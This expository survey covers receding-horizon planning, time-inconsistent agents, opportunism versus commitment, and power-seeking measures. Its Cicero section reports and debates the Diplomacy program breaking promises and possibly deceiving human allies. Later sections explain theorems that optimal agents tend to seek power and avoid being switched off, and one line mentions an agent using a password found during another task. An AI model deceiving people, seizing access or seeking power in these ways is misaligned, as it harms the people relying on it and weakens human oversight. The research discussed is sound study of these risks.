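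Schießl, Selder and colleagues (2026) study less predictable systems in *Stability and performance of stochastic economic MPC*. They replace the best steady state with the best stationary random process, in which individual outcomes vary but their probabilities stay the same over time. They prove that, under similar conditions, the replanner ends up close to this process and performs almost optimally. Their theory treats all possible outcomes at once, but they show that a controller that only measures the current state and replans from there behaves the same way.

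Mair, Schwenkel and colleagues (2026), in *On stability and non-averaged performance of economic MPC with terminal conditions*, point out that a good long-run average still allows arbitrarily bad costs over any finite period. For systems whose best behaviour is a repeating cycle, they prove a bound that includes early costs. Because total costs keep going up and down on a cycle, they measure performance by averaging the running totals.

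### Economists and revised plans

Economists studied replanning at about the same time as control engineers. Steven Goldman published "Optimal Growth and Continual Planning Revision" in 1968 and *Sequential Planning and Continual Planning Revision* in 1969. Later economists used the term rolling plans. *A turnpike theorem for rolling plans* builds on Goldman's 1968 paper, and *Adaptive Rolling Plans Are Good* cites it along with Michael Kaganovich's work on rolling planning from the 1990s.

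A standard growth model shows why a planner who keeps revising short plans might do well. Each year's output is the cube root of the capital stock, and the planner divides it between consumption and next year's capital. The reward is the logarithm of consumption, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. In the last year of every finite plan, the planner consumes all output and leaves no capital. The table shows what happens if the planner carries out only the first year of each plan and then makes a new one.

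| Years in each plan | Share of output saved | Long-run capital, compared with the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 23.1% | 67% |
| 3 | 28.1% | 90% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 97% |
| 5 | 29.8% | 99% |
| Unlimited | 30% | 100% |

Five-year plans are enough to maintain almost the ideal capital stock forever, although each plan, if finished, would use up all the capital by the fifth year. A related property, which economists call insensitivity, is that the early decisions in a long plan depend little on its exact length or on the capital it must leave at the end. *On Specifying the Parameters of a Development Plan* (Dutta, 1991) reviews such results for economies with one or many sectors.

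The table is for a planner that knows exactly how capital turns into output. Dawid's *Long Horizon versus Short Horizon Planning in Dynamic Optimization Problems* studies planners who know only the output and rate of return at the current capital stock and have to estimate the rest. For standard reward functions, both long and short planning horizons lead the economy to its steady state, or to fluctuations around it. When the economy converges, it does so faster than is optimal. The longer horizon is still better close to the steady state.

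### Waiting for a better moment in a cycle

A longer search may not help when the best behaviour is a cycle. Schwenkel, Hadorn and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly discounted economic MPC without terminal conditions for periodic optimal operation*, give an example with a waiting place and two other places, A and B. Waiting for one step costs 1, as does moving from the waiting place to A. Moving from A to B is free, and moving back costs 1.5. The best long-run behaviour is to alternate between A and B, at an average cost of 0.75 per step.

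An agent in the waiting place that searches three steps ahead compares two main plans. Leaving at once has a total penalty of 1 + 0 + 1.5 = 2.5. Waiting one step first has a total penalty of 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, because the search ends just before the move with the 1.5 penalty. The agent therefore waits, and at the next step it makes the same comparison and waits again.

The agent waits forever with any odd horizon of three or more steps, even one of 1,001. With an even horizon, it leaves at once. Whether it waits depends on where in the cycle its search ends, and a longer search can end at the same point.

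One fix is to carry out two steps of each plan before replanning. The agent then waits once, moves to A and joins the cycle, but its designer has to know that the cycle takes two steps. Schwenkel, Hadorn and colleagues propose giving later steps less weight, decreasing linearly towards zero. In a three-step search the weights are 1, 2/3 and 1/3. With these weights, leaving at once has a total penalty of 1.5 and waiting has one of about 1.67, so the agent leaves.

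If the weights on future steps decrease in a straight line, then under suitable conditions performance provably comes close to the best average as the search gets longer, whatever the length of the cycle. Ordinary exponential discounting lacks this guarantee because its weights add up to no more than a fixed amount however long the search is, so the benefits of the cycle may never outweigh the losses from joining it. Schwenkel, Briem and colleagues (2024), in *On discount functions for economic model predictive control without terminal conditions*, extend the result to a large class of weights and find that some of them perform much better than the straight line when the search is short.

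### Strotz and inconsistent plans

In the doubling example, the agent arguably has no good choice to miss. With γ above 1/2 and no deadline, consuming later is always better than consuming now, so even an agent with unlimited foresight has no best time to consume. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an example without this problem. An agent can collect a single reward at any step. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on, always below 1.

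Suppose a reward is worth 1/2 if collected now, 2/3 at the next step, then 3/4, 4/5 and so on. An agent that cares only about the current step and the next one always prefers to wait, so it never collects anything. An agent that discounts the entire future by 0.9 per step compares 0.5, 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6, 0.81 × 3/4 = 0.608 and 0.729 × 4/5 = 0.583. It plans to collect at the third step and does so.

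The first agent is *time-inconsistent* because it changes its plans as time passes even though it learns nothing new. Lattimore and Hutter credit the economist Robert Strotz with showing in 1955 that exponential discounting is the only consistent method if a reward's weight depends only on how far away it is. They extend this to agents whose weights may also change with age. Such an agent is consistent if, at every age, it gives future dates the same relative weights as it did at the start. An agent with a fixed deadline is consistent because the deadline doesn't move as the agent approaches it.

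The three-step agent with the doubling stock fails the test, although it has an ordinary discount factor, γ. It gives its three steps weights of 1, γ and γ², and everything later a weight of zero. This cutoff moves forward with the agent, so at each step the agent gives weight to a date it previously ignored.

Agents that look far ahead can still postpone collecting a reward. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* describes a similar reward that rises towards 1 the longer the agent waits. An agent that maximises its total reward over a fixed lifespan waits longer when that lifespan is longer, and in the limit of an endless life it waits forever and collects nothing.

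Lattimore and Hutter also consider what an agent should do if it knows that its preferences will change. It may be willing to give up some reward to commit itself in advance. Otherwise, it can treat its later choices as the moves of other players in a game. If the three-step agent took this second approach with the doubling stock, it would consume within the first three steps, because waiting is worthwhile only if it expects to consume within the next two steps. It ignores anything later. Predicting its own behaviour would therefore let it consume up to four times its starting stock, but the stock would never grow a millionfold.

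Game programs that search to a fixed depth could have this problem, but Lattimore and Hutter think they rarely do, because few strategic games offer rewards that keep growing while the player waits.

### A controller that kept putting off its arrival

*LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of postponement in a neural network that plans actions for simulated robots. The network receives a few recent images and an image of the goal, then uses a learned model to predict the results of its actions. Each plan has five blocks of five actions. In one task, a pusher has to move a T-shaped object into a target position.

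The original training objective depended mainly on how close the predicted state was to the goal at the end of the fifth block. When the controller replanned after every block, this deadline moved later each time. The table shows the share of 50 test episodes in which the object reached its target.

| Planner | Replans after every block | Replans after every five blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Original objective | 52% | 88% |
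| Arrival-and-hold objective | 94% | 88% |
| Conventional search planner | 34% | 90% |

Bansal and colleagues first suspected a bug, because more frequent replanning normally shouldn't hurt. They ruled out several other explanations, including too little time, since giving the controller four times as many actions left its success rate at about 50 per cent.

A further test used goals that the controller could reach in a single block. With the old objective, its predicted distance from such a goal, measured inside the learned model, was 0.090 after the first block and fell to 0.014 only after the fifth. With the new objective, the distance was 0.015 after the first block and stayed there. The old objective gave both plans the same score because it counted only the final distance. The doubling agent prefers to wait, whereas this controller delayed its arrival even though it gained nothing by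 waiting.

Each replan still brought the object closer to the target. Bansal and colleagues estimated that the distance after a replan was 0.579 times the previous distance plus 0.041. By this estimate, repeated replanning brings the distance down toward 0.041 / (1 − 0.579), or about 0.097, but no lower. The success rates suggest that this was often too far to count as a success, which would explain why extra time didn't help.

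The repair changed only the training. Each training goal came from a recording, so the researchers knew how many blocks after the starting point it had occurred. The arrival-and-hold objective trained the controller to reach the goal after that many blocks and then stay there. During the tests, the controller received no arrival time. The researchers attributed the whole improvement in success to the arrival time, because in further experiments the instruction to stay had no measurable effect on success.

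The gap between 52 and 94 per cent is too large to be chance, but the difference between 94 and 88 per cent is not meaningful with only 50 episodes. The paper's headline success rate of 98 per cent comes from the best of eleven samples of test tasks, and the average across all eleven was 94.5 per cent. The conventional planner's results suggest that postponement is not unique to this network, although Bansal and colleagues did not diagnose that planner in the same detail.

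### Unused strength

Repeatedly replanning before a plan is finished can make an agent strong but stop it from benefiting. This happens to the agent with the doubling stock, which collects nothing until it stops investing and puts off stopping each time it replans. The owner of the machine still benefits because it collects income while maintaining the machine, and replanning postpones only the neglect at the end of each plan.

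But the agent can still use its stock. If someone tells it after 20 steps that its next move will be its last, it consumes 1,048,576 times its starting stock at once, using only a one-step plan. Until then, an observer who judged the agent by its consumption could not tell how much it could do.

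## Opportunism: using chances no plan foresaw

When someone announced that the agent with the doubling stock had only one move left, the agent consumed the stock at once. Its plans had not allowed for the announcement, but it didn't need a new goal to respond. This is a simple case of *opportunism*, which means using a chance the agent had not planned for, because the chance serves an existing goal or scores well on an existing value estimate.

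Suppose a baker who wants a second shop is walking to the bank to ask for a loan when she sees a closing-down notice in the window of a café with good ovens. She goes in and takes over the lease. She could do this because she already had the goal, saw that the notice was relevant to it, and was free to miss her appointment at the bank. If she had already signed a lease elsewhere, she might have seen the chance but been unable to take it.

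If the baker inherited a shop, that would be luck alone, because the baker wouldn't have had to notice or decide anything. Opportunism also needs luck, since the café might have stayed open, but another baker could walk past the same notice and gain nothing. Opportunism differs from following a contingency plan, which specifies both the event and the response in advance, such as "if the café closes, make an offer". It also differs from replanning after a failure, such as trying another lender when the bank refuses the loan, because an opportunist may change course while the current plan is still working.

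A receding-horizon agent needs no special mechanism to use unforeseen chances, because each new search can include actions that have just become possible. However, the agent's model must include the new action, its estimate of the result's value must be correct, and the agent must search again before the chance disappears. If every chance lasts one step, an agent that replans every fifth step misses four-fifths of them. The same conditions affect whether a software agent uses a password it finds during another task.

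### Twenty kinds of opening

Suppose an agent can advance by using any one of twenty kinds of opening. At each step, each kind appears with a probability of 5 per cent, independently of the others, and lasts for that step only. A plan that relies on one named opening at a given step succeeds 5 per cent of the time. The probability that at least one of the twenty appears is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

An agent that can use any opening therefore advances in 64 per cent of steps. It needs about 16 steps on average to advance ten times, while an agent that waits for a particular opening each time needs 200.

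A planner could try to match this by preparing for every combination of openings. Each of the twenty kinds is either present or absent, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations at each step and more than a trillion over two steps. The opportunist deals only with the combination that occurs, running twenty tests, finding one opening on average, and scoring whatever it finds.

If the value of each opening doesn't depend on which others are present, the planner doesn't need a separate plan for each of the million cases, because a ranked list of twenty rules would work just as well. But the list has no rule for a twenty-first kind of opening. An agent that scores the position each move leads to can still use such an opening, provided that its model includes the move and it estimates that position accurately.

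The 64 per cent figure also depends on the openings being independent. If all twenty always appeared together, the agent would find an opening in only 5 per cent of steps. If the openings are independent but the agent recognises only five of the twenty kinds, it advances in 23 per cent of steps. Some apparent openings may also lead to dead ends, and this risk grows with every opening the agent uses.

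An agent can also change course too readily. Suppose each opening takes five steps of work, and the agent switches whenever a new one appears. It finishes an opening only if nothing new appears during the next four steps, which happens 1.7 per cent of the time. If all openings are equally good, an agent that values them accurately would not switch, because being four steps from a reward is better than being five steps away. An agent that overrates new openings might rarely finish any.

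### How people notice chances

In the late 1970s, Barbara and Frederick Hayes-Roth studied how people plan a day's errands. They noticed that planners switched methods when unexpected opportunities arose, sometimes ordering the errands by location and sometimes by priority. *Modeling Planning as an Incremental, Opportunistic Process* (Hayes-Roth et al., 1979) describes a computer simulation of this behaviour.

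The model consists of many "specialists", each proposing one kind of decision. They communicate through a shared record called a blackboard, and no fixed procedure coordinates them. For example, one specialist might record that the chemist is next door to the dentist, and another might use that detail to reorganise the whole route. Murdock's (1997) summary explains that opportunism emerges because the process can move between broad decisions and small details in either direction.

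In the errand study, people found these opportunities while still making the plan. Using a chance that turns up later also requires memory, because the person has to recall the right goal while busy with something else. According to the theory of *Predictive Encoding*, people who put a goal aside store it together with features of situations in which they could achieve it. When they later see those features, the goal comes back to mind. The psychologists Patalano and Seifert found experimental evidence that people store suspended goals this way.

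*Opportunism in Memory* recommends storing a goal with features that make good reminders because they are necessary for success, distinguish situations in which a plan should work, and are easy to identify on sight. For example, someone who needs to tighten a tiny screw in a pair of glasses is more likely to notice the tip of a small knife if they stored the goal with "thin, flat metal edge" than with "jeweller's screwdriver".

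This kind of opportunism involves some foresight. The person with the loose screw knows in advance what sort of object would help, but not where or when one will turn up. Similarly, a value estimate contains knowledge gained before the chance appeared.

Brand and Birnbaum (1990), in *Noticing Opportunities in a Rich Environment*, argue that an opportunistic planner needs to be good at noticing when the conditions for a plan hold. An agent with fifty suspended goals, each with twenty kinds of opportunity, would have to run a thousand tests at every step if it checked them one by one. It can avoid most of that work if what it perceives in the ordinary course of acting reminds it of the relevant goals.

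### The case for keeping to a plan

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in the 1980s that people with limited time to think need intentions that they do not constantly reconsider. An intention settles a question so that later decisions can build on it. Someone who has decided to take Friday's train can book a hotel near the station, and friends can arrange to meet the train. If the traveller reconsidered every hour, nobody could rely on the decision. Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe a family of computer agents built on this idea, with separate representations of beliefs, desires and intentions.

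Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack proposed a way to combine commitment with opportunism. As Pollack explains in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, the agent uses a *filter* to ignore options that conflict with its existing plans. An *override* lets through any that look important enough on first inspection. The agent deliberates only about options that get through.

A small calculation shows when this helps. Suppose a better option appears in 5 per cent of steps, is worth 4 more than continuing with the current plan, and disappears unless the agent takes it at once. A full reconsideration takes time worth 0.5. A quick test takes time worth only 0.02 and detects every better option, but it also gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of steps. The table shows the average gain per step compared with never reconsidering.

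| Conditions | Reconsider at every step | Reconsider only after a quick test |
|---|---|---|
| As described | −0.30 | +0.13 |
| Better options appear in 20% of steps | +0.30 | +0.66 |
| Full reconsideration costs 0.1 | +0.10 | +0.17 |

Constant reconsideration is worthwhile when the world changes quickly or thinking takes little compute. The quick test does better in all three cases, but the example assumes that the test never misses anything.

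Researchers have measured these effects in Tileworld, a simulation from Pollack and Ringuette's *Introducing The Tileworld* (1990). A robot moves around a grid and scores points by putting tiles into holes, while objects appear and disappear at a rate the experimenter sets. *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) used a simplified version to compare *bold* agents, which finished each plan before reconsidering, with *cautious* agents, which reconsidered at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly or planning took a long time, but cautious agents did better when the world changed quickly and planning was quick, because they could abandon hopeless plans and use new openings.

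Pollack repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld, where the robot also had to refuel and could choose between several kinds of task. She tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination. On average, the most committed agent scored higher than the least committed one at every rate of change. The difference was statistically clearest at a rate of 20, on a scale from 1 to 60, and was not significant at either end.

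Pollack attributes the pattern to two opposing effects. In a slow world, few new options appear and the agent has plenty of time to consider them, so ignoring them helps little. As the world speeds up, each interruption does more harm and commitment helps more. At still higher speeds, the agent completes a smaller share of its tasks, so each opportunity it ignores matters more. At the highest speed, both agents failed at nearly everything.

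Pollack's results support commitment more strongly than those of Kinny and Georgeff, who found that cautious agents could perform best in fast-changing worlds. The time needed for deliberation may explain the difference, although the two studies also used different agents and versions of the filter. In both studies, the value of staying open to new chances depended on how long it took to look for them.

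### Cicero's one-turn search

Keeping to a plan is also valuable because other people may depend on it. This matters especially in *Diplomacy*, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Players negotiate privately in pairs before each move, then all reveal their orders at once. They often need another player's support to advance, but no agreement is binding.

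Meta's program Cicero played 40 games against people in an online league in 2022. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that Cicero scored more than twice its opponents' average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than one game.

Each game could have up to sixteen rounds of negotiation and movement, but Cicero searched only one turn ahead:

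1. From the board and its conversations, it predicted which orders the other players were likely to give, considering up to 35 sets of orders for each player.
2. It simulated the position that would follow from different combinations of orders.
3. It scored each position with a neural network that estimated every player's final score.
4. It chose the orders with the best expected result, with a small bonus for orders that fitted its conversations.

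Cicero repeated the calculation whenever it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it played its latest choice. Its search horizon was therefore one turn, though it took into account results up to the end of the game.

Cicero learned its value estimate by playing against itself, with a penalty for straying too far from human play. In simulated games against six programs that imitated people, it averaged 32.0 per cent of the score. With an estimate learned only from human games, it averaged 25.8 per cent. An equal share among seven players would be about 14 per cent.

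The bonus for consistency was small. Cicero picked the action a that maximised

u(a) + 0.003 ln τ(a)

where u(a) is the expected final score as a share of the total, and τ(a) is the probability that a person would choose that action after the same conversation. Suppose Cicero has promised to support an ally, which makes support a hundred times as likely as an attack. The promise then adds 0.003 × ln 100, or about 0.014, to the case for support. If an attack would raise Cicero's expected share of the score by more than 1.4 percentage points, Cicero attacks.

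Cicero therefore had everything opportunism requires. Its network could value positions at any time, its repeated searches could detect a profitable attack, and the bonus was small enough that the program could still break its promises.

The value network took the board and recent orders as input, but not the messages. An attack could therefore affect its estimates, but the network had no direct information about whether the attack had broken a promise. In its announcement, *Cicero AI negotiates, persuades and cooperates with people*, Meta AI says that Cicero could work out that it would need a particular player's support later in the game and then try to win that player's favour. Bakhtin and colleagues, however, report that Cicero reasoned about dialogue only in terms of the current turn's actions and did not model how its messages might affect relationships over the rest of the game. When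 a message concerned later turns, a network trained to imitate people supplied the future moves.

### Did Cicero plan its betrayals?

Cicero sometimes broke agreements with its allies. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, argue that at least one betrayal was premeditated. Playing France, Cicero agreed with Germany on an attack in the North Sea, then told England it would help defend the North Sea against any invader. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind can't explain this, because Cicero had arranged the betrayal with Germany before it made its promise to England. Cicero won the game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

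Cicero's developers gave a different explanation. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes developer Mike Lewis as saying that every message matched what Cicero planned to do at the time, although its plans sometimes changed afterward. Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy expert on the team who had seen the program's internal plans during games, said the same in a Reddit discussion under the account MetaAI_Official.

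Cicero's design supports its developers' explanation for promises it broke in a later turn. Its search ended with the current turn, so it could not have planned to befriend a neighbour now and attack two years later. It could agree to cooperate because that scored best, then break the agreement when the board changed and an attack scored higher. In one such case, Cicero, playing Austria, attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the Russian player asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to attack first. This reply is weak evidence of Cicero's reasons, because the language model that wrote it could have made up a plausible excuse.

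The North Sea case is harder to explain as a change of mind. *We need to talk about Cicero*, an essay on the dispute, concedes that Cicero could have revised its intentions between messages, but calls this an absurd way to think about deception. It argues for judging deception by whether the messages and moves together mislead another player and leave that player worse off.

An agent that searches only one turn ahead can also deceive other players within that turn. Before sending a message, Cicero estimated how it would affect the other players' moves, and it discarded messages that made its own intended move less advantageous. This filter could remove a warning to England about an attack and let a reassuring message through. Another filter was supposed to remove messages that contradicted Cicero's intended moves, but in a test it caught only 65 per cent of them. Together, the two filters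 could favour a misleading message without Cicero planning beyond the turn.

To reply quickly in these games, Meta ran a separate copy of the agent for each conversation, and each copy planned independently. Another possible explanation is therefore that the copy talking to England may have had different intentions from the copy talking to Germany, without any plot or change of mind. The transcript doesn't show which explanation is right, but a record of the intended orders behind each message would help.

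Part of the disagreement is about what deception means. Park and colleagues define it as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, and they do not require the program to have beliefs or goals. By that definition, a program that regularly makes and then breaks promises could be deceptive even if every promise matched its plan at the time.

To detect broken promises, *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) compares players' messages with their later moves in Cicero's games against people. According to USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), the researchers collected more than 27,000 messages from 24 games and converted them into a structured form to check against the players' moves. They found that Cicero won most of its games without mastering persuasion, and listed consistency between words and actions among the abilities a program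 would need to master the game.

*Should I Trust You?* (2025) tries to detect deception earlier by using Cicero's own reward model to flag proposals that are likely to be deceptive. This might warn a player, but if Cicero makes a promise that matches its current plan and breaks it only after the board changes, there is no lie to detect when it makes the promise.

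## Power and open options as things a value estimate can track

Cicero's value network had no separate measure of power, so it could rate a strong position highly only if strength tended to win points. More generally, there is reason to expect value estimates to rise with power. If an agent gains an option and loses nothing, its best possible result can't get worse, because it can ignore the option. The exact value rises only if the new option serves the agent's goal better than anything it could do before, so the same option may raise the value for one goal and leave it unchanged for another.

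### Average value over many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, build a measure of power from this idea. They take a range of goals, each a reward function R that gives every state a reward. For each goal they work out the best an agent could do from a given state, and then they average the results:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V_R(s) − R(s)]

V_R(s) is the value of state s under the best policy for R, and E is the average over goals. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns a discounted total into an average per step.

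Suppose an agent stands in a lobby with two doors. One leads to room A and the other to a hall, from which the agent must go on to room B or room C. All doors lock behind the agent, so it stays forever in whichever room it enters. Each place has an independent random reward between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.

An agent in room A has no choices left, so its power is the average of one random reward, 1/2. An agent in the hall can pick the better of two rooms, so its power is the average of the larger of two random rewards, 2/3. The lobby's power is 2/3 + γ²/12, which approaches 3/4, the average of the largest of three rewards, as the discount factor γ approaches 1.

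The discount factor γ also affects how often the hall is the right choice. Room A gives a reward of A at every step. The hall gives its own reward for one step and the better room's reward from then on, which averages (1 − γ)H + γM per step, where H is the hall's reward and M is the better room's. Since A is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that it is the smaller of the two equals the average of the other figure:

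(1 − γ)/2 + 2γ/3 = 1/2 + γ/6

An agent that cares only about the next step prefers the hall for half of all goals, while a very patient agent prefers it for two-thirds.

A short search has a similar effect to impatience. An agent that adds up the undiscounted rewards of the next n steps and ignores everything later chooses the hall for 2/3 − 1/(6n) of goals, which is 50 per cent for one step, 58 per cent for two and 65 per cent for ten. But an agent that searches one step ahead with exact values for its own goal chooses the hall as often as a patient agent with unlimited foresight.

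### What the theorems prove

These percentages depend on how the example assigns rewards. Turner and colleagues avoid choosing a distribution by shuffling the rewards of any given goal among the states. Suppose the three rooms are worth 10, 5 and 0, and the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. The hall is the better choice in four of the six ways to assign these rewards. Whenever room A is the better choice, swapping its reward with room B's makes the hall better. So for any starting goal, the hall is the better choice in at least as many shuffles as room A is.

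The proof needs a symmetry in which one choice offers a copy of everything the other offers, once some pairs of states have swapped labels. The version of the theorem that covers every discount factor also requires the copy to match step by step. The lobby doesn't meet this requirement because the agent reaches room A in one step but room B in two. If an anteroom stood between the lobby and room A, the hall's side would contain a full copy, and the theorem would apply.

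Another version covers agents that maximise average reward, and it compares only the states or cycles in which the agent could end up. It applies to the lobby as it stands, and to many tasks in which someone can switch the agent off, if a single permanent state represents being off. In Pac-Man, a move into a ghost leads only to the "game over" screen, while the other moves keep thousands of possible endings available. Most shuffles of any reward function therefore favour staying alive, including shuffles unrelated to the game's real score.

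The theorems concern optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent observes fully, and they don't imply that gaining power is always the best move. In one of Turner and colleagues' graphs, an agent can move to a state with power 3/4 or one with power 2/3. The less powerful state is the better move for two-thirds of goals, because for those goals the more powerful state is a detour. This is possible because power is an average of how well the agent could do across goals, while the theorem about choices is about how many goals favour each move.

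Power also matters less where the agent can undo its moves. If the agent can move between two states in either direction with certainty in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the states' power differs by at most 1 − γ, or 0.01 when γ is 0.99. For a patient agent, large differences in power therefore come mainly from choices that are slow or impossible to reverse, such as entering a room that locks.

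### Agents that do not optimise

Real agents rarely find the best policy. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a weaker condition. A decision rule is *retargetable* from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one if some rearrangement of its goal turns every choice of the smaller set into a choice of the larger. They prove that such a rule chooses the larger set for at least half of the rearrangements in which it prefers one set to the other. If the rule can be redirected in n distinct ways, at least n times as many rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

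The simplest example has three outcomes in Pac-Man: death, a cherry and an apple. The table shows how several rules behave under each of the six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes.

| Decision rule | Orders favouring survival | Orders favouring death | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the best outcome | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Choose the worst outcome | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Choose at random, strongly favouring better outcomes | 4 | 2 | 0 |
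| Choose at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Choose at random, ignoring value | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always choose death | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Every rule except the last is retargetable. Even an agent that wants the worst outcome usually has to stay alive to get it. Turner and Tadepalli prove the tendency for every rule whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the available outcomes.

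This covers rules with limited lookahead, but the tendency may not be towards power. One example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which a character explores a temple full of traps. At the start the player has five actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. An agent that maximises only its immediate reward tends to choose one of the other four because there are more of them. If every action except climbing down were fatal, this agent would tend to die. By contrast, an agent that searches 1,000 steps ahead and picks the best final screen tends to leave the first room, because far more screens lie outside it.

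A receding-horizon agent that scores only the positions at the end of its search thus tends to favour moves that lead to many different positions within H steps. If it also uses a value estimate, the tendency depends on whether changing the goal would change the estimate, which for a trained network depends on the training. Turner and Tadepalli point out that DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning program, could not learn to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge* whichever items its reward favoured, so changing the reward could not redirect it to the other rooms.

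They also conjecture that value iteration, a method that repeatedly applies the Bellman equation, shows the tendency if it stops after a long but finite time. This holds in the lobby. Value iteration that starts from zero makes the same choice after n rounds as an n-step search, so the agent favours the hall for more than half of all goals from the second round onwards.

### Counting reachable futures

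An estimate can also track options without reference to any goal. *Empowerment* measures how much an agent's next n actions can influence its later state. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, compares it to a combination of two ideas from control theory: how far an agent can affect the world, and how much of that effect it can observe. In symbols,

Empₙ(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ)

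Here I is mutual information, the number of bits that the state after n steps reveals about the actions, and the maximum is over all probability distributions for choosing those actions. If nothing happens by chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach, so eight reachable states give 3 bits. Chance lowers empowerment. For example, a switch that always works gives 1 bit, but one that does the opposite of what the agent intends 10% of the time gives 0.53 bits.

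The original version of empowerment, by Klyubin and colleagues, uses open-loop sequences of actions. According to *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), a later version by Capdepuy allows closed-loop agents. The choice of sensors also affects what an agent seeks. According to *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), an agent whose calculation includes only location sensors will seek places from which it can most influence its future location.

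*Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) describes empowerment as a possible objective for choosing actions, because it gives every state a number. Suppose an agent starts in the centre of a room measuring three squares by three. A doorway in the middle of one wall leads to a tunnel three squares long and one square wide, which opens into a very large hall. At each step the agent can stay or move to a neighbouring square, but not diagonally. It moves to the neighbour with the highest empowerment, or stays if no neighbour has higher empowerment than its current square. The table shows how many squares it can reach from each point on the way.

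| Agent's square | Within 2 steps | Within 3 steps | Within 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the small room | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Doorway | 9 | 12 | 13 |
| First tunnel square | 7 | 11 | 16 |
| Second tunnel square | 5 | 11 | 19 |
| Third tunnel square | 7 | 13 | 23 |
| Entrance to the hall | 11 | 19 | 29 |

With two-step empowerment, the agent never leaves the centre of the small room. With three-step empowerment, it moves to the doorway and stops there. With four-step empowerment, the number of squares the agent can reach rises with each move, so it walks through the tunnel and well into the hall, where it can reach 41 squares. It looks five steps ahead, one for its own move and four for the empowerment of the next square. At the start, those five steps reach only one square of the hall, so the agent's early calculations did not include the strong position where it ends up.

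An agent whose empowerment count covers fewer steps can compensate by searching more moves ahead. From the doorway, an agent with three-step empowerment would have to search three moves ahead to find a square with a higher count, the third tunnel square, which has a count of 13. Huberman dealt with the same kind of gap by adding levels to her chess program's ladder.

Learning could also close the gap. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) notes that empowerment treats each state as a separate problem and, unlike value iteration, uses no information from neighbouring states, so the hall's high score does not raise the doorway's. If the agent received its empowerment as a reward and learned a value function from it, the hall's advantage could spread back through the tunnel one square at a time.

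Causal entropic forces apply a similar idea to physical systems. Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed them in 2013. The force on a system in state X is

F = T∇S(X, τ)

where S is the entropy of all the paths the system could follow during the next τ units of time, ∇ gives the direction in which S rises fastest, and T sets the strength of the force. The force pushes the system towards states with a greater variety of possible futures. In Wissner-Gross and Freer's simulations, a particle in a box moved to the middle, and a cart swung a hanging pendulum upright and kept it balanced. Neither system had the outcome as a goal. The look-ahead was always τ, so a position whose advantages appear only after that time exerts no pull.

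Entropic forces depend on how many paths are possible, whether or not the agent could choose between them. Random noise can therefore raise a state's entropy without giving the agent more control, but noise usually lowers empowerment.

How agents guided by such quantities behave depends on whose options are counted. Turner and colleagues cite simulations of games in which an agent that minimised a human player's empowerment became an adversary, while agents that maximised a person's empowerment were helpful. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes a design that discourages agents from changing their own options by reducing their reward when an action changes their ability to achieve a set of auxiliary goals. This made the agents cautious about irreversible side effects in small grid worlds and in more complex ones based on Conway's Game of Life. In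 the small grid worlds, it worked even when the auxiliary goals were random. Since the penalty applies to any change in ability, the agents lose reward for gaining power as well as for losing it.

### Where the measures disagree

Turner and colleagues give cases in which empowerment is misleading. One problem is the choice of n. Suppose four villages each have a single road to the same market town, and a traveller has to move every day. From any village, the traveller must be in the town after an odd number of days but can be in any of the four villages after an even number. Empowerment is therefore 0 bits for odd n and 2 bits for even n, so it does not converge as n grows. Turner and colleagues' measure avoids this problem because it weights all future steps by the discount factor.

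Empowerment can also fail to measure control over the route. Suppose a traveller chooses between two places for lunch, then stays permanently at one of two inns. In one region the lunch choice fixes the inn, and in the other the traveller can choose either inn after either lunch. In both regions, the traveller could be in two possible places after each step, so empowerment is always 1 bit. But if each place has a random reward between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.5, power is 0.62 in the first region and 0.67 in the second.

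Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, avoid this problem by measuring influence over the whole route, which gives 1 bit in the first region and 2 bits in the second. They still find a deeper mismatch between influence and success. For example, a wheelchair user might be offered one of two control panels. The first sets a lamp to any of 1,024 colours, and the second takes the user to any of four rooms. The first panel gives 10 bits of empowerment and the second gives 2, but only the second helps someone who wants to go to a room.

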